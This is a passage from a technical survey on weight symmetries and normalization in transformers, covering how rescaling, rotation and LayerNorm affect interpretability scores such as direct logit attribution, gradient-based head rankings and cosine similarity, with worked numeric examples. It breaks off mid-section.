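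Some models have a second shared factor. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 divide the summed output of a layer's heads by a measure of its size before adding it to the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that per-head scores that skip this step are about three times what the heads actually write. The remedy is to check that the parts add up to the whole, rejecting totals that are too high as well as too low. This check catches a forgotten factor, but it can't distinguish between the four rows of the table that all sum to 0.849.

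### Taking the factor out of GPT-2

How much this matters in a real model depends on how much S changes when one component is removed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) compared direct logit attribution with direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 stretches of text, each 512 tokens long. The average difference between the two scores was 49.07% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval about 30% to 66%). That is a large error for direct logit attribution, which people often read as a head's contribution.

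They then removed its cause by replacing the changing divisor in each normalization layer with a constant, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model, so they went one layer at a time and fine-tuned in between, starting with the normalization before each MLP, then before attention, and last before the unembedding. During training they also penalized differences in vector size between positions. Training took 300 steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out web text, the new models had a loss 0.01 to 0.07 higher than models that kept normalization and had the same amount of fine-tuning.

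In GPT-2 small without normalization, direct logit attribution necessarily had 0% error, since the two formulas are identical when S is constant. Attribution patching was a more informative test. This fast method uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt's run into another's, and researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused many of its errors. But Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate on 480 sentences of the "Mary and John" type, so the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer.

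The exact credits are also for a different network, since the GPT-2 without normalization only approximates the original. The two models differ in a way that matters for the example with a and b. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, with large weights and about the same effect on every logit, so direct logit attribution gives them no part in preferring one token to another. But when Baroni and colleagues fixed three of these neurons, one at a time, at their average values, the original model's predictions got worse, while the same intervention had no effect in the model without normalization.

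These neurons seem to work much as b does, by changing S. Replacing S with a constant removed their means of contributing rather than revealing their true contribution, and the new model was in fact overconfident. The difference was stranger in GPT-2 XL. Without normalization, its average loss on The Pile, a large text collection, was about 130, against 2.4 for the original, because it failed catastrophically on a tiny share of the texts. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the old ones, which seems right.

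### Normalization's part in self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads partly compensated. Researchers call this self-repair, which suggests that some component responds to the damage, but a decrease in the normalization factor S can produce part of the same effect without any such response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how. (Their "direct effect" is the score with S frozen, which is direct logit attribution, or DLA, in the terms used here.) If S is the factor before an ablation and S′ the factor after it, and nothing else reacts, then

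change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the component's DLA

For b, S/S′ is 5/3 and the change in DLA is 0, so the logit changes by 2/3 × 0.849 = 0.566, as before. A more realistic example is a token with a logit of 10 and a head whose DLA is 0.5. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. This drop is almost two fifths smaller than the 0.5 expected from the head's DLA, because the 2% change in scale applies to the whole logit and not only to the head's share.

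S tends to shrink because a head that favors the correct token often writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the vector. Rushing and Nanda tested this in Pythia-160M, a small open model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalization follows a last-layer head. For one such head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its DLA was highest. S fell on about 91% of them when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. For another last-layer head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit although the head's DLA was positive. A later section covers the choice of replacement value.

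Across several models, they estimate that the final normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Ratios on single tokens were so extreme that they capped each one between 0% and 100% before averaging, and they present the result as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. They say they first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but this part of self-repair looks more like a side effect of dividing by the normalization factor.

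Normalization explains a much smaller share of the compensation under a different intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four language models judge whether statements were true. They moved the activation of each of the one or two most important neurons towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neuron. Later neurons compensated, but an audit of three of these later neurons found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation and opposed it in half of the comparisons.

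The two results are compatible. Deleting a contribution tends to shorten the vector and so lower S, whereas swapping in another contribution need not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletion experiments still have to control for S. They attribute the rest of the compensation to neurons that already opposed the key neurons in the intact model, and that push back less when the signal they oppose weakens. If they are right, much of what looks like a backup starting up was already active before the deletion.

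### Freezing the factor in gradients

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) freezes S because of this compensation. The method scores components with gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. In the example, multiplying each component's vector by the gradient of the logit gives 0.543 for a and −0.543 for b if S is free to change. The scores sum to zero because scaling a and b by the same factor doesn't change the normalized vector. Edin and colleagues argue that ordinary gradients therefore underestimate important components. Treating S as a constant when computing gradients brings the scores back to 0.849 and 0.

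They tested this choice by using their method to rank input tokens with and without freezing S. One measure is how far the model's prediction falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so a higher score is better. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the freeze lowered the score for Llama-3.2 1B from 0.69 to 0.36 but raised it for Qwen-2.5 3B from 0.61 to 0.67. On this measure, the method did at least as well on Qwen without the freeze on all six datasets. On a companion measure, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens, it did worse on Qwen without the freeze on five of the six. Freezing S usually helped, even though S was free to change in the network whose behavior the scores were meant to predict.

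Whether to freeze or recompute S depends on the causal question. Edin and colleagues make the same point about another part of their method. Freezing S suits someone who wants to know which tokens a head's output points towards, given everything else in the stream. Someone who plans to delete the head or is looking for confidence neurons needs to recompute S.

### An exact split with no factor to share

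A model trained without normalization can still be hard to read, so the shared factor is not the only problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one such model, trained at the AI company Anthropic, with one layer, four attention heads, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each logit is exactly the sum of a direct contribution from the current token and its position, a contribution through attention, and a contribution through the MLP, so direct logit attribution and direct effect agree perfectly.

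The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model should predict "E" after "IN". The direct path ranks " Mrs" highest, attention ranks "ely", and the MLP ranks "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly.

The direct path also contains a connection from "IN" to "utions", the strongest that "IN" has to any output token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This contribution is real, and any exact split has to include it. But how much it affects the prediction depends on how probable the token already is. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30% raises the probability to 76%, while adding 2 to that of a token at 0.01% raises it to about 0.07%. Turner and colleagues therefore measure a connection's "effectiveness", its estimated effect on the model's output probabilities. For connections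 that lead straight to a logit, it is

½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

where w is the strength of the connection, s is how active its source is, and p is the probability of the target token. The connection to "utions" has a large w, but the other paths outvote it and keep p tiny, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best connections from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness, "E" comes second, behind "T".

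An effective connection doesn't necessarily help the model, so Turner and colleagues remove it and measure the average change in loss over a large amount of text. The connection to "utions" is slightly harmful. It probably remained after training because weakening it would disturb useful connections, since the residual stream has only 256 entries for 4,096 tokens and the model can't adjust each pair of tokens separately.

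They divided the whole model into about 331 million such connections, using a transcoder for the MLP and a correction term for the transcoder's errors. The model's loss was 3.38 nats, and removing the least effective 70% of connections raised it by only 0.01. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% helped on average. The most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful connections were mixed in the middle of the range, so no cutoff separates the mechanism from the noise the model tolerates.

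Large contributions can also mostly cancel one another. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which divides direct logit attribution further into learned features, gives an example in which a final layer is credited with 0.7 logits. Features for verifying and checking contribute 3.5 logits within that layer, but other features offset most of this. Turner and colleagues found a similar case in a feature that responds to line breaks in code. The feature depends on attention to code-like tokens earlier in the text, together with negative direct inputs that keep it from responding to other kinds of whitespace. Its largest positive direct inputs come from the token's position in the text, which suggests that it tracks position, but position signals brought in by attention almost exactly cancel them, and what remains is roughly constant.

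## Rescaling paired weights inside attention heads and neurons

The exact rewritings so far moved scales and constants from one layer to the next. Others change weights within a single attention head or neuron without changing what it sends to the rest of the network.

An attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

score_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

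Multiplying W_Q and any query bias by c, and dividing W_K and any key bias by c, leaves the attention scores unchanged because the two factors cancel. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 3) have a dot product of 5. With c = 2, they become (4, 2) and (0.5, 1.5), whose dot product is also 5. Models also divide the dot product by a constant, which makes no difference here. A head's output likewise depends on the value and output matrices only through their product W_O W_V, so multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c leaves the output unchanged.

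### Mixing the entries of queries and keys

Rescaling each pair by a single factor is the simplest case. As Zhao and colleagues describe in their survey, one can also replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K for any invertible matrix M, and change the value and output matrices in a similar way. If M multiplies the first entry of every query by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, the query (2, 1) becomes (20, 1) and the key (1, 3) becomes (0.1, 3). Their dot product is still 5, but their cosine similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.08.

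The cosine between two keys also changes. The keys (1, 3) and (3, 1) have a cosine of 0.6, but after the rewriting they become (0.1, 3) and (0.3, 1), with a cosine of 0.97. This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by discarding stored keys that closely resemble others in the same head. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that KeyDiff can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. They dispute that the geometry of the keys explains why KeyDiff works, but not that it works. They instead measure the distance between two keys by the average squared change in attention score when one replaces the other. For the query in the example, replacing one key with the other changes the score by 2 in both versions.

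Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which reduce this freedom. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. A rewriting must then preserve the score at every distance between two tokens. Yao and colleagues show that, if the speeds all differ, this leaves one rotation and one positive scale for each pair of entries. Kim mentions only a single scale for the whole head, which understates the freedom. Because the scales can differ between pairs, RoPE doesn't fix the cosines between keys. It acts only on queries and keys, so it doesn't restrict the value and output matrices.

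Grouped-query attention, another common design, makes several query heads share one key head and one value head. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* notes that all the query heads in a group must then use the same rescaling factor. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts how many numbers can be chosen freely when rewriting a layer's query and key weights without changing what the layer computes. A basic transformer with H heads and D entries per query has H·D² of them, while a layer with RoPE and G groups has G·D. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, has four key heads and 32 query heads with 64 entries each, so the count falls from 131,072 to 256.

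Even the number of heads isn't fixed. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out that one head can be split into two with the same attention pattern, one with α·W_O W_V and the other with (1 − α)·W_O W_V. α can be any number, so the split is as arbitrary as the one between the two neurons with output weights 100 and −94.

### The same freedom in neurons

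The toy networks 2·ReLU(3x) and 6·ReLU(x) already showed the rescaling of a ReLU neuron. Llama-style models use a gated kind called SwiGLU:

neuron output = SiLU(g · x) · (u · x) · d

Here g, u and d are the neuron's gate, "up" and "down" weights, and SiLU is another smooth function similar to ReLU. Multiplying u by c and dividing d by c leaves the layer's output unchanged. Rescaling g can't be offset in the same way, because SiLU(cz) is not c·SiLU(z).

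In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested how rescaling neurons affects a method that removes the neurons whose activations vary least. In the toy example, the neuron's variance is nine times higher in 2·ReLU(3x) than in 6·ReLU(x). Asiaee rescaled the neurons of a ReLU network by factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared which ones the method kept before and after. The overlap (neurons kept in both versions divided by neurons kept in either) was 0.35, about what random selection would give. Multiplying each variance by the squared size of the neuron's output weights cancels the effect of rescaling, since 9 × 2² = 1 × 6², and raised the overlap to 1.0.

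The better score did not necessarily produce a better network. When Asiaee pruned a small image transformer and then fine-tuned it, every method, including random removal, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy.

### How a gradient score moves

A common way to rank attention heads is by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, on the assumption that a larger gradient means a more important head. If W_Q is three times as large and W_K a third as large, a nudge of a given size to W_Q has only a third of its previous effect on their product. The gradient for W_Q therefore shrinks by a factor of 3, while the gradient for W_K grows by the same factor. If a and b are the original squared gradient norms for W_K and W_Q, the head's combined score after rescaling is given by

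S(c)² = ac² + b/c²

Suppose one head has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = 4. Their scores are √2 ≈ 1.41 and √8 ≈ 2.83, so the second head ranks higher. Rescaling the first head by c = 3 raises its score to √(9 + 1/9) ≈ 3.02 and reverses the ranking, although each head still attends to the same tokens and writes the same vectors as before.

The score can't fall below √(2√(ab)), but it has no upper limit. Kim uses this to prove that rescaling can put the heads in any order. The theorem requires a differentiable loss and at least two heads. Each head must be independently rescalable by any positive factor without changing the function or the loss, and both of its gradients must be nonzero at the starting weights. Under grouped-query attention, the heads within a group can't be rescaled separately, so the theorem applies to groups of heads.

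The proof gives a procedure for producing a desired ranking of the heads. One chooses a number above every head's minimum score, assigns each head a target above that number in the desired order, and solves ac² + b/c² = (target)² for each head's rescaling factor c. Kim applied this procedure to a 12-head layer of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentence sentiment. Factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking, and no logit changed by more than about 0.000008.

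### Auditing trained models

Kim devised an audit to find out how much this matters in practice. The researcher first rescales a copy of the model and checks that its logits and predictions match the original's. If they don't, the audit stops, since any later difference could come from a changed function. If they match, the researcher computes the gradient scores in both versions and compares the rankings and the decisions based on them, such as which heads to prune. Finally, the researcher repeats the comparison with a score that should not depend on the scales.

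The main experiment consisted of 66 audits, each of one pair of matrices in one layer of a text classifier such as BERT or RoBERTa. The rescaling factors ranged from 0.125 to 10 across a layer's 12 heads. In the median audit, one of the three heads with the largest gradients remained in the top three after rescaling, which is also the median overlap between two random sets of three heads from 12. The overlap ranged from none to all three. For TinyLlama's SwiGLU neurons, the overlap was higher relative to chance. About 35% of the top 128 neurons stayed in the top 128 after rescaling, compared with the 2% expected from random selection among 5,632 neurons.

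Kim also pruned whole models by removing the 15% of heads with the lowest scores. The original and rescaled versions differed most for an ELECTRA model that classifies sentiment with 95.18% accuracy. After pruning, the original version scored 50.92%, close to guessing, and the rescaled version scored 94.84%. Of the 22 heads removed from each, 18 were the same. The original version lost every head in its last layer, while the rescaled version kept two of them, which may well account for the gap.

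The published weights gave the worse result here, so a researcher can't solve the problem just by leaving them unchanged. But this was the most extreme of 14 such comparisons, and a changed ranking often does little harm.

Raw gradients are still the right quantity to use when planning further training, because ordinary gradient descent changes the two versions differently even though they compute the same outputs. In the 66 audits, a training step with the same learning rate changed the products of the paired matrices roughly 10 to 23 times as much after rescaling, to a first approximation. However, the size of that step does not measure the head's importance to the current output.

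### How unbalanced ordinary models are

Kim imposed all these factors, and ordinary training doesn't seem to make paired matrices so uneven. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to make the two matrices in each pair equally large. Kim also trained a DistilBERT model for three epochs and found the imbalance unchanged to three decimal places. This may be because, in theory, very small gradient steps preserve the difference between the squared sizes of two such matrices, so a pair that starts out balanced tends to stay balanced.

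Smaller factors also disturb the rankings less. In 324 audits of DistilBERT, the average overlap between the top three heads changed as follows:

| Range of factors | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.787 |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.605 |
| 0.125 to 10 | 0.512 |

Even the mildest range, from 0.5 to 2, can matter for pruning. It produced a 17.89-point difference in accuracy between the two pruned versions of a RoBERTa model trained to recognize paraphrases, and a 0.46-point difference for a RoBERTa sentiment model. Kim argues that if a decision changes in this range, the variation already present in ordinary models is enough to change it. That doesn't follow, because that variation covers a much narrower range, from 0.837 to 1.077.

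Compression can introduce larger rescaling factors. Some methods deliberately rescale neighbouring weights to suit low-precision storage, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches for rotations of a head's values for the same reason. Rankings based on gradient scores computed after such a step depend partly on the scaling or rotation chosen to suit the storage format.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the trained model. But they argue that a property that varies between equivalent versions of the model belongs to the weights and the training run that produced them. They say a researcher who wants to claim more should show that the property recurs across runs with different random seeds.

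### Scores that do not depend on the scales

The toy network is small enough to compare the remedies by hand, using the gradient of its output at x = 1 with respect to each weight. In 2·ReLU(3x), the input weight is 3 and the output weight is 2, with gradients 2 and 3 respectively. In 6·ReLU(x), the weights are 1 and 6, with gradients 6 and 1.

| Score | 2·ReLU(3x) | 6·ReLU(x) | Changes that leave the score the same |
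|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3.61 | 6.08 | None of these rescalings in general |
| Gradient after balancing | 3.46 | 3.46 | One factor per pair |
| Path-normalized score | 8.49 | 8.49 | One factor per pair |
| Invariant product score | 1 | 1 | Any invertible mixing within the pair |
| Ablation | 6 | 6 | Any change that preserves the component's output |

Balancing rescales each pair until its two parts are equally large, here √6 each, before computing the gradient, so a researcher can keep using an existing score. The path-normalized score multiplies each weight block's size by its gradient's size, so a factor of 3 in one cancels a factor of 1/3 in the other. Neither method handles the mixing of entries, such as multiplying only the first entry of each query by 10.

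The invariant product score measures how the loss responds to a change in the product itself. In the toy network, the score is each weight's gradient divided by the other weight, which equals 1 in both versions (2/2 and 3/3 in one, 6/6 and 1/1 in the other). Kim derives a corresponding formula for matrices, which subtracts the changes that either matrix could produce so that they aren't counted twice. The formula requires full-rank matrices and a loss that depends on the pair only through their product. Query and key matrices don't meet the second condition in models with RoPE, which applies a rotation between them that varies with the distance between tokens.

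Rescaling did not change the top three heads chosen by balancing, the path-normalized score or ablation in any of the 66 audits. This stability doesn't show that the chosen heads were the most useful. When Kim pruned the paraphrase model in four rounds, balancing removed the same heads from both versions, but accuracy was 88.24%, slightly below the 89.22% and 89.95% from the two raw rankings. Invariant scores can also disagree with one another. If the toy neuron computed 60·ReLU(x), ablation would give 60 instead of 6, but the product score would still be 1, because it measures sensitivity to a change in the product rather than the size of the contribution.

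Rescaling does not affect head ablation. The head writes the same vector in both versions, so removing it or replacing it with its average has the same effect, and its direct logit attribution is also the same. Moving the value biases was different because it changed which component wrote part of the output. Rescaling also leaves the head's attention patterns unchanged. Ablating a single entry of a query, key or value can give different results, however, because mixing changes what that entry contains.

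Rescaling also leaves gradients with respect to the input unchanged, since they depend only on the function the model computes. Kim checked this on an image classifier by comparing the gradients for individual pixels in the original and rescaled versions. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.99998 on each of 32 images.

### Reading a head from its products

Theus and colleagues treat W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V as the canonical representation of a head because every equivalent rewriting of the head's weights leaves both products unchanged. With RoPE, the query–key product becomes a family of products W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K, one for each distance Δ between two tokens, where R(Δ) is the rotation for that distance.

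Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses this family to measure how much a head's scores can depend on position. For each distance, Bento subtracts the unrotated product from the rotated one and compares the size of the difference with the size of the unrotated product:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

The distances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can handle. Suppose a head has only two entries per query and key, and both matrices copy the same two entries of the residual stream. If the pair rotates by an angle θ over a given distance, the ratio at that distance is 2 − 2cos θ, which is 2 for a rotation of 90 degrees and about 0.0003 for a rotation of one degree. A head has a low ρ if it relies mainly on pairs of entries that rotate slowly.

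Bento compared ρ with a standard behavioral test for induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, so after "A B … A" they predict "B". The test gives each head an induction score based on how strongly it does this on repeated random sequences, whereas ρ requires no text. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the lower a head's ρ, the higher its induction score.

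| Model | Rank correlation | Ten strongest induction heads lie in |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

This is a lot of information to get from weights alone, and it makes sense, because a head that looks for a matching token should do so wherever the token is. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for an induction head. The correlations support "not sufficient" better than "necessary", particularly in Mistral, where the lowest 30% is a broad range. Bento also stresses that ρ measures a head's capacity to use position. A head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given text, but when a head's ρ is exactly zero, its scores cannot depend on position at any distance tested.

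The measure also changes under some exact rewritings. Adding the same amount to all of a token's attention scores leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but it can change the products and therefore ρ. According to Bento, training should discourage this, since weight decay penalizes large weights that don't affect the output.

Folding a normalization layer's scale γ into W_Q and W_K also changes the entries of their product and usually changes ρ. Two researchers could get different values of ρ for the same head if only one of them folded in the scale. Equivalent rewritings inside the head don't change the product, but its entries still depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream.

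## Rotating and stretching the space of activations

The coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary too. Let R be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths. (Mirror images count as rotations here.) A researcher can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it:

writing matrices: W → R·W

reading matrices: W → W·R⁻¹

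The writing matrices are the embedding table and the output matrices of the heads and MLPs, whose output biases rotate too. The reading matrices are the query, key and value matrices, the neurons' incoming weights and the unembedding. When the stream holds Rx instead of x, each reading matrix still computes W·R⁻¹·R·x = Wx. *ARO* (2026) points out that all layers must share the same R because they all add to the same stream.

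The normalization steps in between don't get in the way, because RMSNorm's divisor S depends only on the length of the vector, which R preserves:

RMSNorm(Rx) = Rx / S = R · RMSNorm(x)

*GLF-Q* (2026), a method for storing image models at low precision, relies on this identity. The identity holds only once the learned scales are folded into the weights, since they multiply each coordinate separately. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. But if the writing weights are centred, RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm, and then any rotation works.

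In the earlier example, the components a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4) and the unembedding vector (1, 0) gave a logit of 0.849. Rotating everything by 45 degrees turns a into (2.12, 2.12), b into (−2.83, 2.83) and the unembedding vector into (0.71, 0.71). The stream still has length 5, so S remains 3.536 and the logit remains 0.849. In the original version, only a writes to the first coordinate, so a researcher might say this coordinate stores the evidence for the token. In the rotated version, both components write to both coordinates, so the claim is false. The credits and direct effects of a and b are the same in both versions.

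*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated language model gives the same outputs as the original. The paper adds that such changes can generally go undetected, which matters when checking whether one model is a disguised copy of another.

### Why stretching fails and neurons are different

Unlike rotating the stream, stretching it can change the logit. Suppose a researcher multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and divides the first entry of every reading vector by 3. Every dot product between the stream and a reading vector stays the same, but the stream changes from (3, 4) to (9, 4), so S rises from 3.536 to 6.964 and the logit falls from 0.849 to 0.431. Without b, the logit would fall from 1.414 to 0.471. The logit roughly halves with b and falls to a third without it, so no fixed correction to the weights can restore both values.

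Stretching all coordinates by the same factor is harmless because S grows by that factor too (apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). Without normalization, as in the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied, any invertible stretch of the stream would give an exactly equivalent model.

MLP neurons allow far fewer of these transformations, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive 1 and −1, so their activations are (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Apart from special cases such as duplicate neurons, ReLU allows only the reordering and positive scaling described earlier, and GELU allows only reordering.

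A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or training singles out, so individual coordinates may carry meaning. MLP neurons have one because of the activation function. The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, at least once the normalization layers' scales are folded into the adjacent weights. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these scales, which are separate for each coordinate, as one of the few things that can tie the stream to particular axes.

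### Axes that training singles out

Researchers therefore expected no individual coordinate of the residual stream to stand out. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers held values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers lined up with the axes. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates with no special axes, a large feature should spread across all the coordinates, each getting about 1/36 of its size. A typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model instead had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates.

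They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. A vector that points in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, while a vector with one nonzero entry and 1,279 zeros has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. High kurtosis is good evidence of a privileged basis, though a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out.

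Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. When they replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has one scale for all coordinates, the outliers remained. Another possible cause was floating-point arithmetic. It loses precision when adding numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large features on their own coordinates might help. But rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. They also trained models with random rotations built in wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and these models learned as well as the ordinary one. With a single rotation shared by all layers, the outliers disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers compute. With a different rotation at each point, the outliers almost vanished.

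That left Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. The direction of the step therefore depends on the axes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves along (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates in both cases. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached this explanation by elimination.

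Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis.

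Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a more complicated picture. They built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient into random coordinates, computes Adam's step there and rotates it back. They also used a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights add up to less than 1. These are some of their results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters:

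| Optimizer | Normalization scales | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared | Modified | 140.0 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared | Modified | 5.0 |
| SGD | One shared | Modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Ordinary | 323.0 |

The first four rows support the Adam explanation, but the last two show that Adam's axes are not the only cause. Longer training runs suggest that, with ordinary softmax, the outliers occur mostly at the first token. Separate normalization scales bring the outliers back even when the optimizer works in other coordinates. The 2023 experiment could not have revealed this, because it removed the separate scales but kept Adam, which still produced outliers.

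Other evidence links the outliers to the optimizer and its settings. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grows more slowly with a lower learning rate, with a larger constant in Adam's divisor, or with SOAP, an optimizer that doesn't adapt its steps along the standard axes. Those axes seem to help Adam in some settings. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating the space of weights made Adam worse at training transformers but made no difference for ResNet-50, an image classifier. OrthoAdam, however, predicted text about as well as Adam.

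Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that the outliers have a function, because a huge coordinate increases the divisor S and so shrinks everything else, much as b did. When they capped the stream's values at 100, training a model with 2 billion parameters failed. In a version with gated attention, which needs fewer extreme values, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The learned scales on outlier coordinates were also tiny, 0.006 in one case against an average of about 1, so the outlier adds little to the next layer's input. This could explain why separate scales bring outliers back, because one small scale can shrink an outlier for every reading matrix at once, but only if the outlier lies on an axis.

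Even so, models don't need these outliers. When Qiu and colleagues added a small learned gate after each normalization, the largest value fell from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. In the open model Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens. Folding the scales and rotating the model spreads that value over all the coordinates without changing S. If a direction in the stream controls the stream's scale, it still does so after the rotation, but it no longer lines up with coordinate 1423, an axis that training happened to single out.

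Those axes still matter when compressing the model. When Kaul and colleagues stored an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 bits, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 13.4 to 3,578. For the model trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, it rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

### Equivalent models that training drives apart

The same dependence on axes appears inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers that differed only by such a rotation, using the same data in the same order for both. To measure the effect of rounding, Singh also trained pairs that differed by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

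Under Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as those of the perturbed pair. By the end of training, the rotated pair's query–key products differed by 56% in relative distance. Under SGD, the rotated pair differed no more than the perturbed pair. (Kim's audits showed that SGD does treat rescaled versions differently.) A rotation that leaves the function unchanged at the start of training can therefore lead Adam to a different function. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) deliberately single out a direction in this space, an approach discussed in a later section.

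### What a cosine depends on

Rotations preserve the angles between vectors, but stretches don't. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Stretching the first axis by 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is 8/10 = 0.8. If a reading vector changes from (2, 1) to (2/3, 1) to compensate, its dot products with the two vectors are still 3 and 1. Any linear readout adjusted this way gives the same outputs as before, even though the two vectors have gone from unrelated to very similar as measured by cosine similarity.

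Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found this problem in recommender systems. Their models give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. X is the table of users and items, the rows of XA are the user vectors, and the rows of B are the item vectors. They compared two training objectives:

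(1) ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

(2) ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

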